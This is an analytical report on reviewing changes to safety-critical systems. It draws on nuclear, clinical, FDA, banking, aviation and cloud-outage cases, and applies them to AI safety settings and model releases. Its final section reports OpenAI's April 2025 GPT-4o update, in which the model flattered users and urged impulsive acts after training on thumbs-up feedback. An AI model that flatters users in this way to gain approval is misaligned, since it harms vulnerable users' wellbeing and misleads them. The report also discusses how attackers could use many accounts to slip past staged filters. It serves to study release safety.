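Even a good review gate could do harm if staff had to wait for a signature during an emergency. The NRC therefore allows a plant's staff, under paragraphs (x) and (y) of another rule, 10 CFR 50.54, to take reasonable action in an emergency that departs from the licence or the technical specifications. The action must be immediately needed to protect public health and safety, and there must be no immediately apparent action within the licence that would give adequate or equivalent protection.

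Suppose the technical specifications forbid opening a certain valve while the reactor is running, but opening it is the only obvious way to keep the fuel covered with water. At least one licensed senior operator must approve the action before anyone takes it. Senior operators supervise the control room, so this approval can take seconds. The company must then tell the NRC within an hour. The exception covers only the emergency action, so a company that wants to keep the new arrangement afterwards must go through the normal process.

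In US clinical research, an ethics committee called an institutional review board must approve a study before it starts. The board must have at least five members of varied backgrounds, including a scientist, a non-scientist and somebody with no other connection to the institution. Under 45 CFR 46.108, it must also approve any change to the study before researchers make it. The only exception is a similar one, for changes necessary to eliminate an apparent immediate hazard to participants. The FDA's parallel rule for drug and device trials, also in the Code of Federal Regulations, has the same exception in almost the same words.

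If several participants in a drug trial faint shortly after taking their dose, the researcher can stop or reduce it immediately, without waiting for approval from the institutional review board (IRB). A researcher who only thinks a lower dose might work as well must ask the board first. The University of Wisconsin–Madison IRB expects emergency changes to be rare. It requires a report within five business days for studies of investigational devices and 14 for all others, and the researcher must explain why the change could not wait. At Johns Hopkins, the board must then decide whether the altered study is consistent with participants' continued welfare (Johns Hopkins Medicine's *103.9 Organization Policy on Review of Changes in Approved Research* (2025)). This later review matters because a hurried protective change can cause harm, for instance if participants become ill after suddenly stopping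 a drug.

The exception for immediate hazards is narrow. When researchers learn of a new risk, they need to add it to the consent form, which counts as a change to the study. In 2008 the US Department of Health and Human Services told a government cancer research programme that the board must approve such revisions in advance unless they are necessary to eliminate an immediate hazard (HHS). New participants could not join until the revised consent documents were ready, which pauses recruitment but ensures that everyone who joins has been told about the risk.

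Each field's exception applies only if people could be hurt while waiting for approval. A change doesn't qualify just because it adds a safeguard or because waiting would be expensive. The managers at Flixborough could not have used either exception to restart their plant, because they were hurrying to limit lost production. At a reactor, a senior operator must approve the action first, while a researcher can act alone and explain later. The research rule leaves more room for honest mistakes, and for researchers to describe a convenient change as urgent, so the board depends heavily on the report it receives afterwards.

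### Approving future changes in advance

The FDA can approve a range of future changes to a medical device in advance, along with the tests each change must pass. The maker can then introduce those changes without applying again. This arrangement is a pre-approved envelope, and the FDA calls its version a predetermined change control plan.

These plans suit devices that use AI, because their makers often want to retrain the software on new data. Makers normally need the FDA's permission before significantly changing a device, and a new application for every retraining would be slow. The FDA suggested the plans in a 2019 discussion paper, and Congress later gave it explicit legal authority to approve them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control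 Plan for Artificial Intelligence-Enabled* (August 2025), is not binding, so a maker can propose another approach that satisfies the law.

The guidance recommends that a plan contain three parts:

- **A description of the modifications.** The maker lists the specific changes it intends to make. A general wish to improve the software is not enough.
- **A modification protocol.** This sets out how the maker will develop, test and introduce each change. The previous edition, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan for Artificial Intelligence-Enabled* (2024), divides it into data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures.
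- **An impact assessment.** The maker weighs the benefits and risks of the planned changes and explains how it will reduce the risks.

Suppose a company sells software that examines photographs of moles and flags possible melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The software works with one type of camera, and the company plans to extend it to two others. In the description, the company names the cameras. In the protocol, it commits to collecting images from each one, retraining the software and testing it on 200 melanomas not used in training. The new version must detect at least 90% of them without raising more false alarms than the old one. In the impact assessment, the company notes that the new images might include too few people with dark skin, and promises to report results for them separately.

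The FDA examines the plan along with the device. If it authorises both, the company can later retrain the software, run the tests and release the new version without another application. If the new version detects only 85% of the melanomas, the company can't release it under the plan. The review therefore sets conditions that the company must meet for each release, and the quality of the plan depends on how well the FDA and the company chose them.

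Choosing them is difficult because a version that really detects only 87% of melanomas would still pass the test of 200 about one time in eight, by luck. If the company produced five versions of that quality and tested each on fresh images, at least one would pass nearly half the time. The protocol should therefore limit the number of attempts or require a larger test.

The version used for comparison also matters. Suppose the software starts out detecting 92%, and the plan allows each version to be up to one percentage point worse than the last. After ten updates within that limit, the software could detect only 82%. Comparing every version with the original would prevent this. A series of minimal increases under 50.59 could build up similarly.

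Caption Guidance, which the FDA authorised in February 2020, was an early device with a predetermined change control plan. It uses AI to guide people, including medical staff who are not ultrasound specialists, through taking ultrasound pictures of the heart. In its 2021 action plan for AI medical software, the FDA noted that the manufacturer had used the change control plan to cover future modifications. The FDA's guidance on these plans also includes hypothetical examples, such as software for adjusting ventilators and for checking the position of feeding tubes on X-rays.

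Some changes still require a new application even when the maker has a plan, and the guidance explains which ones (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). Changes outside the plan follow the ordinary rules, so the maker needs a new application if a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or if it gives the device a major new use. The mole company would need one before it marketed its software for diagnosing eczema. It would generally also need one to change the plan itself, for example to lower the 90% requirement after a disappointing test. According to the Congressional Research Service, the law exempts a change that fits the plan only if the device remains safe and effective.

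The manufacturer runs the tests and decides whether each new version has passed. The FDA sees the method in advance but doesn't approve each result before release. If the manufacturer uses poor test images or makes a mistake in its analysis, the FDA might not find out until it inspects the manufacturer's records or doctors report problems.

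## Do approval committees catch bad changes?

Accident reports contain little about changes that went well, but IT departments keep better records. A large bank makes tens of thousands of changes to its software and equipment each year, gives each one a ticket and logs the incidents that follow. Many banks send their riskier changes to a change advisory board, a committee that assesses, approves and schedules them. The share of implemented changes that cause an incident is called the change failure rate, and a committee that catches bad changes should lower it.

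### A million changes at British financial firms

In 2021, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published a review of more than a million changes that financial firms had made to live systems in 2019. Most firms had told the regulator that their change management was mature, yet changes accounted for 17% of the nearly 1,000 serious incidents reported to it that year. The FCA asked 23 banks, insurers and other firms for 18 measures, such as the number of changes of each type and the incidents they caused. It also took complete change and incident logs from four more firms, held workshops with staff and sent board members a confidential questionnaire. It grouped the firms by how well their changes had gone and looked for traits the successful firms shared.

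About 1.6% of all changes caused an incident. This rate is approximate because the FCA gives the total as 13,767 incidents in one place and nearly 20,000 in another, without explaining the difference. Firms classed nearly 68,000 changes as major, meaning high in risk or impact. These usually need approval from management and a committee, but 3.8% of them caused an incident. Emergency changes often get a faster, reduced review, and only 1.5% of the roughly 33,000 emergency changes caused a new incident.

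Firms send major changes to a committee because those changes are riskier to begin with, so their failures don't show that review makes changes more dangerous. People at the FCA's workshops blamed the failures on complexity and on the difficulty of splitting these changes into smaller parts. The emergency figure may be too low, because when a fix goes wrong, staff may not log a new incident if the one for the original fault is still open.

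The FCA was more troubled by how rarely committees rejected changes. They approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and at some firms the committee rejected none all year. The FCA suggested that many committees may perform a "flight control" role, which presumably means keeping changes from interfering with each other, rather than checking whether each one is sound.

Other findings in the review favour governance. Firms that had kept the same governance arrangements for more than a year had a lower proportion of failed changes. So did firms that used broad technical and business knowledge to work out what a change might affect, and firms that managed risk every day rather than occasionally. A firm whose systems run well has less reason to reorganise its governance, so long-standing arrangements could be partly a result of success. Expertise is easier to accept as a cause, since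 Flixborough and Geismar both went wrong because they lacked someone who understood the hazard.

### What an approval rate can show

A high approval rate is weak evidence that a committee is rubber-stamping changes. Suppose engineers submit 1,000 proposals, 50 of which would cause an incident, and the committee rejects 50. If it chooses those 50 at random, it will stop only two or three of the harmful changes, and about 5% of the 950 it approves will cause an incident. If 30 of its 50 rejections are harmful changes, 20 harmful ones remain among the 950, or about 2.1%. The approval rate is 95% in both cases, and it would also be 95% if the committee rejected all 50 harmful changes and nothing else.

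The FCA's figures are consistent with both useless committees and fairly good ones. If the committees stopped no harmful major changes, about 3.8% of the proposals they received were harmful. If they stopped a third of the harmful ones, about 5.6% were harmful, and stopping that third could have required rejecting only about 2% of all proposals.

Counting rejections also leaves out other ways a committee can help. An engineer who expects hard questions may test a change more thoroughly before the meeting, or withdraw it. The committee may approve a change only if the engineer adds a way to reverse it, which still counts as an approval.

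A committee that rejects nothing for a year can have helped only in these other ways. A year without rejections would be surprising at the average firm in the review, which made roughly 3,000 major changes. But the FCA doesn't report how many changes the committees with no rejections considered, or how many they sent back for more work. A firm's ordinary records also can't show whether a rejection was right, because the rejected change never ran.

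### Can approvers tell which changes are risky?

Researchers at two banks have tested the risk ratings that approvers receive. In *Learning from Change*, Kapel, Lennartz and colleagues (2026) studied about 175,000 changes that the Dutch bank ING made in one year, about 2.4% of which caused a high-priority incident. Before anyone approves a change, software scores its risk from 0 to 100, using rules about factors such as its complexity and the services it affects.

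The score was little better than chance. Given one change that caused an incident and one that did not, the harmful change would have the higher score about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Only about 4% of the changes rated as high-risk caused an incident. Kapel and colleagues then trained several machine-learning models on past changes. The model that was best at ranking such pairs got them right 71% of the time, but only about 5% of the changes it flagged caused an incident.

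At the Royal Bank of Canada, the person requesting a change fills in a questionnaire about its risk. About four approvers then review the request, and a review takes 10 minutes on average (Arulpragasam, Henrysson and colleagues, 2026, *SENTRY*). The questionnaire flagged only about 20% of the changes that went on to cause major incidents. The researchers, most of whom work at the bank, say that people who know how the scoring works can shape their answers to make a change look safer. Their replacement, a model that also searches for similar past changes, flagged 22 of 35 harmful changes (63%), but the sample is small and the researchers were testing their own tool.

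Both studies may make the old ratings look worse than they were. If approvers stopped the most dangerous of the high-scoring changes, or engineers took extra care over them, fewer of the high-scoring changes that went ahead would have failed. The results also depend on staff recording which change caused which incident. An earlier study at ING, *On the Difficulty of Identifying Incident-Inducing Changes*, explains that poor data often makes this hard to determine.

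Neither study measured the approvers' own judgement. An experienced engineer may notice a danger that the score doesn't reflect, but would find this hard with 10 minutes and a misleading score. Four approvers who all rely on the same questionnaire also don't provide four independent checks.

### What surveys of software teams found

The best-known evidence against committees comes from DORA, a research programme on software teams that is now part of Google Cloud. *Accelerate* (Forsgren, Humble and Kim, 2018) compared teams that needed approval from an outside manager or committee with teams that did not. The survey data dates from 2014 to 2017, according to Octopus Deploy's *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work*. Teams that needed outside approval delivered more slowly, released less often and took longer to recover from failures. Outside approval had no correlation with the change failure rate.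 The book concludes that outside approval is "worse than having no change approval process at all".

DORA returned to the question in *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019*. It recruited almost 1,000 respondents through mailing lists and social media, and by asking participants to pass the survey on. Respondents reported how often their organisation released software, how long a change took to reach users, how long the organisation took to restore service after a failure, and what share of changes degraded the service and needed a repair. DORA used these answers to sort respondents into four groups, from "low" to "elite" performers.

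People whose organisations required outside approval for significant changes were 2.6 times more likely to be in the low group. DORA found no evidence that formal approval was associated with fewer failures. Approval might make matters worse because engineers who have to wait for a signature put more changes into each release, and a large release is more likely to break something. DORA tested this explanation and says that its data supported it. People who clearly understood how to get a change approved were 1.8 times more likely to be in the elite group, so part of the problem may be confusion about the process.

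The survey is much better evidence about speed than about safety. It asked for failure rates in bands, and the lowest band was 0% to 15%. The FCA's rates of 1.6% and 3.8% both fall in that band. If a committee had cut a bank's failure rate from 10% to 2%, the bank's answer would not have changed. The figure of 2.6 also partly measures delay, because slow delivery helped to put an organisation in the low group.

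Poor performance could also be the reason organisations have committees, since DORA observes that they often respond to failed releases by adding approvals. Old, tangled software could lead to both poor performance and committees. A survey taken at one point in time can't separate these explanations. DORA also acknowledges that its sample probably leaned towards people who already knew about DevOps, an approach that brings software developers and operators together and usually favours light approval.

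Other surveys have found much the same, with similar weaknesses. Puppet and CircleCI, which sell automation software, surveyed more than 2,400 people for their *2020 State of DevOps Report*. Firms that relied heavily on committees, several levels of management and fixed release times were nine times more likely to have an inefficient approval process. But the report defined an efficient process partly as one that needs only one approval and less than two weeks' waiting, so the result is close to true by definition.

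The findings on evasion are more informative. At firms that combined heavy approval with a lot of automation, people commonly reported that approvers had passed changes without proper consideration, or that teams had bypassed the process without consequences. People at these firms were also the most confident that their process worked. At firms with heavy approval and little automation, staff mostly followed the rules. So a strict process doesn't always lead to evasion, but a company can't tell whether it has from how confident its employees are in the process.

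*The New Change Management*, an article by the research company Forrester, reports that sending every change to a committee did not correlate with failure rates or service availability, while effective change management correlated with much better availability. Forrester reasonably argues that the DORA research is about who should approve changes and does not show that companies can do without a process.

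The FCA counted incidents from firms' own records instead of asking for estimates, and its findings support part of DORA's case. Firms that made smaller, more frequent releases had fewer failures. Firms that used DevOps for more of their work had slightly more failures, though the FCA thought its sample was too small to draw a conclusion. The evidence for small changes is therefore stronger than the evidence for abolishing approval committees.

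### The role DORA leaves for a committee

DORA's guidance on approvals says that a colleague on the same team should review each change during development, with automated tests to catch errors early. This still prevents people from approving their own work, as many regulations require. Companies should also identify high-risk changes early and examine them more closely.

Under this arrangement, a committee would keep teams informed about each other's changes and help them improve how they work. It would also weigh in on important trade-offs, such as whether to launch sooner at greater risk to the business. Loosening an AI safety setting can involve this kind of trade-off, so DORA's advice gives little reason to keep such a decision away from a committee. The advice does suggest that the committee shouldn't spend its time on routine edits.

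The harms in these studies, unlike a dangerous answer from a model, are also mostly outages and service faults. People tend to notice these and staff can usually repair them, so fast detection and recovery can make up for a lighter review. If a developer set a classifier threshold too high, a model could give someone instructions for making a weapon while every server worked normally. Staff might not log an incident, and restoring the old threshold would not take the instructions back. The evidence that committees add little to software reliability can't settle whether they would catch a change like this. Reviewers might foresee the harm more easily than an outage, because the setting deals directly with the danger, or less easily, because models behave in unexpected ways.

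### Why reviewers miss faults

One reason is that committee members are often far from the work. DORA says that committees are good at spreading news of a change, but that people so far removed from it may not understand what it will do. Members learn about the change mainly from the proposal, which won't include hazards the engineer overlooked.

A reviewer who is closer to the work may miss the same problems as the engineer. A colleague who helped to design a change is likely to know the system well, but also to have made the same assumptions. The managers who approved the bypass at Flixborough worked at the plant, and at San Onofre nobody had recognised the error in the calculations for the new steam generators. The FCA also regards peer review as prone to human error. These risks are a reason to include someone who knows the subject but did not work on the change. Neither a distant committee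 nor a team reviewing its own work is guaranteed to include such a person.

Large batches are another reason. Suppose each small change has a 1% chance of containing a serious fault. A release with 20 of them has about an 18% chance of containing at least one, and reviewers would have to consider 190 pairs of changes that might interfere with each other. If they suspect one change, they may have to delay 19 good ones to stop it, which makes refusal harder to justify. If the release then fails, staff have 20 possible causes to investigate.

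Splitting the release helps with most of this, but not every change can be split. Large firms told the FCA that changes required by new regulations often have fixed deadlines and are hard to break up. Reviewing each part separately also makes it easier to miss a fault that appears only when the parts run together.

A change can also grow after reviewers have seen it, as happened with the Boeing 737 MAX. Its engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and sat further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which automatically lowered the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

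Boeing originally designed MCAS to act only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres, when sensors detected both a steep angle to the airflow and a high G-force. It could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016, after test flights, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and removed the G-force condition. A false reading from a single angle sensor could then trigger it, according to the House of Representatives transportation committee's final report on the aircraft (2020).

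According to the US Department of Transportation's inspector general (2020), Boeing did not send certification documents detailing this change to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had to certify the aircraft. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the people who decided how much training pilots would need told the inspector general that they did not. The House committee found that the FAA officials who let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual were also unaware of the redesign.

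The Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), a panel from NASA and the aviation regulators of several countries, found that information about MCAS had reached the FAA in fragments, through groups that had little contact with one another. The National Transportation Safety Board (2019), which investigates accidents in the United States, found that Boeing's own simulator tests for its hazard assessment had not included a false reading from the angle sensor. Such a reading would also have set off several cockpit warnings while the pilots were trying to work out what was wrong.

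On 29 October 2018, false readings from one sensor on Lion Air flight 610 caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly, and the crew lost control. Much the same happened on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 on 10 March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

The late redesign was one of several causes. Boeing had been too optimistic about how pilots would respond, and the Lion Air aircraft had a badly calibrated sensor. Adding more reviewers at the FAA would have done little good if nobody told them what had changed. The international panel thought FAA technical staff would probably have demanded a closer examination if they had fully understood MCAS, although the panel had the benefit of hindsight. A rule that an approval covers only the limits in the original proposal could have prompted that examination. Under that rule, the approval would have lapsed when Boeing raised the limit from 0.6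 degrees to 2.5, and the engineers who had assessed the smaller movement would have had to assess the larger one.

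## What differs when a change reaches everyone within minutes?

Boeing's engineers had time for a second look at MCAS between its extension in 2016 and the first crash in October 2018. At a large internet company, a change may break something everywhere less than a minute after release. The company's software depends on both code and configuration, the values that control how the code behaves, such as a size limit or a list of blocked addresses. System prompts and classifier thresholds are also configuration.

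Companies have often checked configuration less carefully than code. Cloudflare carries traffic for many websites and filters out attacks. According to its *Code Orange* (2025), Cloudflare's new software had to pass several gates before it could handle traffic worldwide, while configuration changes skipped those gates and could reach 90% of servers within seconds.

Attackers change their tactics quickly, so a security company wants its newest defences in place at once, and a customer who blocks an address expects the block to work immediately. But editing a value can trigger a dormant fault in the code, as CrowdStrike, Google Cloud and Cloudflare all discovered, even though it looks less dangerous than rewriting a program.

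### Three companies, four outages

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs in the core of Windows, where a fault can crash the whole computer. It released new versions of the software in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. The files that described the latest attack techniques didn't go through these stages, according to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024).

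In February 2024 CrowdStrike added a new kind of detection. According to its *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the definition listed 21 fields, but the program supplied only 20 values. The mismatch was harmless as long as the 21st field contained a wildcard, which matches anything. All 12 automated test cases had a wildcard there, and so did the first four files that went to customers. On 19 July a new file contained a specific criterion in the 21st field. The validation software passed the file because it was also written for 21 values, and customers' machines crashed when the program read past the 20 values it had.

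CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but machines that kept crashing could not stay online long enough to download the corrected file, so people had to fix many of them by hand. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows computers.

Google's outage began with code that had already been through a staged rollout. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page post by a Google Cloud customer, reproduces Google's incident report. A program called Service Control checks whether each request to Google Cloud is authorised and within the customer's quota. On 29 May 2025 Google added a new quota check and released it region by region. Nothing went wrong, because no policy yet used the new code. On 12 June a policy with blank fields entered the database, and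 copies reached every region within seconds. The new code could not handle blank fields, so Service Control crashed repeatedly worldwide.

Google's engineers found the cause within ten minutes. They had already built an off-switch, but needed about 40 minutes from the start of the outage to apply it everywhere. In some of the larger regions, so many copies of the program then restarted at once that they overloaded the database. The outage also disabled the system Google used to notify customers, and the first public notice came about an hour late.

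Cloudflare uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot, and every few minutes it sends its whole network a new list of the traits the model should consider. Cloudflare (2025) traced its outage of 18 November 2025 to a change in database permissions that more than doubled the list's length. The new list exceeded a limit of 200 traits, and the software that read it crashed.

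Cloudflare was introducing the permission change gradually, which made the fault harder to diagnose. Only part of the database had changed at first, so the system produced both good and bad lists and sent each one to the entire network. The network kept recovering and failing again, and engineers suspected an attack. A gradual change can therefore have sudden effects if another system distributes the results to everyone.

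Customers on an older version of Cloudflare's software saw no errors, but the classifier gave every request a score of zero, so those who blocked suspected bots turned away many genuine visitors. This is the closest parallel to a faulty AI safety filter, because the servers kept working while the classifier's decisions were wrong.

The second Cloudflare outage, on 5 December, happened while the company was protecting customers from a newly disclosed vulnerability in React, a popular tool for building websites. To inspect each request properly, its firewall had to hold up to one megabyte of it in memory instead of 128 kilobytes. Engineers released this change gradually and noticed that an internal testing tool didn't support the larger size. They didn't need the tool at the time, so they switched it off through a system that reaches every server within seconds. Switching it off triggered a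 bug that had been in the code for years (Cloudflare (2025)).

| Outage | Time to full reach | Scale | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | No exact figure; machines could receive the file for 78 minutes | 8.5 million Windows machines | About 99% of machines online again after ten days |
| Google Cloud, June 2025 | Seconds | Requests worldwide; no count of customers | 40 minutes to apply the off-switch; up to 2 hours 40 minutes in one large region |
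| Cloudflare, November 2025 | No exact figure; new lists went out every few minutes | Most of the company's core traffic | About 3 hours for the main repair, 5½ for everything |
| Cloudflare, December 2025 | About 1 minute | 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare carries | 25 minutes |

Cloudflare later said the November outage lasted about two hours and ten minutes, but its original timeline shows errors starting at 11:28 and the main repair at 14:30, about three hours later.

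### What the December outage means for urgent safeguards

Cloudflare was already rolling out the larger memory limit, a protective measure, in stages. The outage came from switching off the tool, a housekeeping change that protected nobody. Because the tool had no effect on customers' traffic, this change could probably have been released more slowly. The engineers followed their standard procedure for the off-switch, but nobody had ever used the switch on that type of rule.

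A company that exempts urgent tightening from advance review should therefore apply the exemption to each change separately, as clinical research does with its immediate-hazard exception. Judged separately, the larger memory limit might have qualified, but disabling the tool would not have. Off-switches also need testing in advance on everything they might have to turn off, because their first use will often be urgent.

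Staging a protective change also delays protection for some users. Suppose a repaired filter would prevent 1,000 harms a day, and the developer gives it to a quarter of users on the first day and another quarter each day after that. Over the first three days, 750, 500 and 250 people suffer harms that an immediate release would have prevented, 1,500 in all. Now suppose the repair might itself be faulty and harm 100,000 people if everyone received it. If the first stage would reveal the fault, staging would spare 75,000 of them. On average, staging then prevents more harm than it allows if the chance of such a fault is above 2%. A developer might well put the chance higher than that after a series of rushed repairs, but it may be much lower when staff are only restoring a setting to last week's value.

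### How a staged rollout works

Before Cloudflare releases new software, the team responsible must decide which measurements will show success or failure, how quickly to widen the release and what to do if it fails. Cloudflare then follows roughly these steps:

1. The new version first handles only the traffic of Cloudflare's own employees.
2. Software watches the chosen measurements, such as the error rate. CrowdStrike now also watches for crashes, sudden rises in false alarms and slow performance, and allows extra time at each stage for problems to appear.
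3. If a measurement crosses its limit, the rollout stops automatically.
4. If the measurements stay good, the release widens to a larger share of customers, beginning with those on free plans, and the checks start again.
5. After a failure at any stage, the system restores the previous version without waiting for a person, and can alert the team.

The team decides in advance what counts as failure, so rollbacks can be automatic and nobody has to debate during an incident whether a rise in errors is bad enough to justify one. Free customers bear more of the risk under this arrangement, which may be tolerable when the risk is a broken web page but is harder to defend when it is dangerous advice.

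A staged rollout would almost certainly have contained the CrowdStrike failure. If the company had first sent the file to one in a thousand of the machines that crashed, about 8,500 would have gone offline, and somebody would have noticed within minutes. The December fault at Cloudflare was just as easy to notice.

Staged rollout did not catch the fault in Google's new code, which reached every region without processing the value that would crash it. Each stage tests a change only under the conditions present at the time. A stage's usefulness also depends on what the team measures. A team that counted only server errors would have missed the zero scores at Cloudflare, and OpenAI's small user tests of the faulty GPT-4o update in April 2025 had favourable results.

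### What the companies changed

CrowdStrike began releasing its attack-description files in stages and testing each one, and it let customers choose when and where to install them. It also made its build software check that each definition has the right number of fields. Customers that delay an update get more warning of faults but go longer without the newest protection.

Google promised to spread policy data gradually, even where the business wants every region to have the same data at once. It also promised that changes to critical programs will be off by default when released, so that engineers can enable them region by region. According to Ventrata's copy of the report, if a Service Control check malfunctions, the system will let the request through instead of blocking it.

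Cloudflare finished its repair programme in spring 2026. It built a tool that releases configuration changes in stages, as it does with software, and a server that can't read a new file keeps using the last good one, according to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026). The company says its internal configuration changes no longer reach the whole network instantly "in most cases", so some presumably still do. It also wrote mandatory engineering rules, and an AI reviewer checks all code against them and refers possible violations to a person. Cloudflare says these rules would have stopped both of its 2025 outages. This is plausible because engineers wrote some of the rules with those bugs in mind, but it is weak evidence that the rules would stop a different bug.

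None of the three companies proposed an approval committee in its post-mortem. They relied mainly on automated tests, staging and quicker recovery. CrowdStrike also hired two outside firms to review its code, and one of them or another reviewer may have looked at the release process. This emphasis seems right for faults that crash computers, because a program can check a count of 21 more reliably than a committee can.

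An AI developer could adopt most of these measures, but should be careful about letting requests through when a check fails. For Google and Cloudflare, an outage was worse than a few unchecked requests. But if a classifier that blocks biological weapons questions breaks down, letting everything through removes the safeguard for every user at once. If a last good version is available, falling back to it avoids the problem. Otherwise somebody has to decide in advance, for each safeguard, whether the model should answer without it or stop answering.

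### How much harm a small first stage prevents

Suppose an AI service has 100 million daily users, and a new setting harms one user in 100,000 each day. If the developer gives it to everyone and takes three days to notice the problem, the setting will have harmed 3,000 people. Starting with 1% of users would reduce that to 30, even if the developer still took three days to notice. Thirty cases should be enough to detect the problem if this sort of harm is otherwise uncommon.

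Now suppose the setting harms only one user in 10 million each day. A 1% stage has a million users, so it produces one case every ten days on average. A three-day stage would produce no cases about 74% of the time. The developer would then give the setting to everyone, and it would harm ten people a day, or 3,650 a year.

To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, the developer could run the 1% stage for 30 days or a 10% stage for three days. Either way, the setting would harm three people on average during the stage. Choosing the smaller group would not reduce that harm, because the developer needs the same total amount of use to have the same chance of seeing a case.

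Even then, somebody has to recognise that the change caused a single case. If the same million users already suffered ten similar harms a day from other causes, one more every ten days would go unnoticed. How much this matters depends on the harm. Ten failed log-ins a day among 100 million users are trivial, but one set of working instructions for a weapon could be a catastrophe.

### Harms that staging and rollback handle badly

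Some harms take longer to appear than any reasonable rollout stage lasts. Suppose a looser content rule leads a model to encourage a few users to stop taking a medicine, and they fall ill six weeks later. By then the setting has reached everyone. The developer may never hear about the illnesses, and if it does, it has to work out which change caused them. Cloudflare released changes to one of its systems more than 50 times in one week in 2026. At that rate, about 300 releases would come between the change and the illnesses. The small, frequent releases that DORA's research supports make sudden faults easier to trace, but they don't help much with harms that appear weeks later.

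Rollback restores the earlier setting, but it can't always undo what happened while the new one was in force. Cloudflare had this problem in February 2026 because of a change it made, under its own safety programme, to automate the removal of internet addresses that customers no longer wanted it to handle. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) explains that when the program requested the list of addresses to delete, a bug made the request return every address.

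The program worked through the list gradually, so an engineer was able to stop it after it had withdrawn about 1,100 blocks of addresses, a quarter of those that customers had brought to Cloudflare. Many customers could restore their own service with a switch. But the program had also deleted the settings that connected about 300 of the blocks to Cloudflare's products, and engineers didn't finish restoring them until more than four hours after stopping the program. An AI developer can't take back a dangerous answer the way Cloudflare could restore those settings.

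People who look for weaknesses can also defeat staging by using many accounts. If a developer assigns 1% of accounts at random to a looser filter, an attacker with 100 accounts has about a 63% chance of getting at least one into the group, and needs only one. A setting that reaches 1% of users may therefore reach a much larger share of the people trying to misuse it, who have no reason to report what they find.

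The opposite error, in which a small stage misses a real danger, is just as likely. If only ten of the 100 million users are both willing and able to do serious harm, a random 1% stage would include none of them about nine times in ten. The measurements would then look fine because nobody in the stage had tried to do serious harm. Starting with employees or verified customers makes the stage safer, but a good result from them is even weaker evidence of what attackers could do.

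Released model weights are the extreme case because rollback is impossible. Nobody could have withdrawn the open-weight model that Hugging Face's staff used in July 2026, and nobody could withdraw one from someone planning an attack either. The developer can publish a safer version, but nobody has to install it. Offering the model through the developer's own servers for a few months first would help, but the developer can't correct problems it discovers after publication in copies people already have.

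### What review before release can add

Review would probably not have prevented most of these outages. Cloudflare's engineers tested and reviewed the February change before merging it, but according to Tuber and Trumic, they concentrated on what customers would do themselves and missed what the program would do on its own. Reviewers are more useful where the first few cases would do too much harm for the developer to wait and learn from them.

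For rare harms, reviewers can insist on tests that don't depend on waiting for a user to make a dangerous request. At one case every ten days, a 1% stage would need about 27 years to produce 1,000 cases. Testers who know roughly which requests are dangerous could write 1,000 of them and run them in an afternoon. The results would cover only the dangers the testers thought of. CrowdStrike's 12 test cases, for example, all had the same gap. A reviewer who didn't write the tests is more likely to ask which realistic case is missing.

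Reviewers can also match the length of a stage to how long the harm would take to appear. If a change might cause illness after six weeks, three days of good measurements should not be enough to widen the release. The developer would need to record which users had the new setting and when, so that it could compare the groups later. Keeping some users on the old setting for months would be expensive and sometimes unfair, especially if the new one turns out to be safer, so this makes sense only for a few changes.

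When attackers are the concern, a red team can try the weakened setting before any outside user has it. Reviewers would then see results from people deliberately trying to cause harm, which a trial on a random 1% of the public may not provide. They can also ask what an attacker could obtain in the hour or day before anyone notices, and refuse the change if that is unacceptable, even if staff could reverse the change quickly.

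The case for review is strongest before a developer publishes weights, because publication can't be reversed. A refusal would leave defenders such as Hugging Face without the new model, but the developer could still change its mind and publish a month later.

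## What went wrong when AI companies changed prompts, models and content rules?

Review before release helps only if reviewers see the change and act on what they find. Between 2022 and 2026, several AI companies had problems with changes that had passed a review or should have had one. The public mostly heard about these changes because something went wrong, so they are more useful for seeing how review fails than for judging how often it succeeds.

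### OpenAI launched despite its testers' doubts

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 made the model sycophantic, or overly agreeable. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI accepted that this could be a safety problem, particularly for people's mental health. It said that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than a year earlier.

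The trouble probably began in training. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, software scores them on qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Each of these scores is called a reward signal. The update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that its changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

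Before OpenAI launched the new version of GPT-4o, its automated evaluations generally looked good and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged flattery. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o and had researchers working on related problems, yet none of its pre-launch evaluations measured it. The company launched the new version despite the testers' concerns because the evaluation and A/B test results were good, and later said that this was "the wrong call".

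The A/B test was weak evidence on this point because it measured much the same thing the new reward signal had trained the model to produce. Suppose 1,000 people try the update. It is slightly warmer than before with 990 of them and encourages the other ten to quit their jobs on impulse. If those ten like the encouragement and press thumbs-up, the approval rate rises and the harmful responses are counted as successes.

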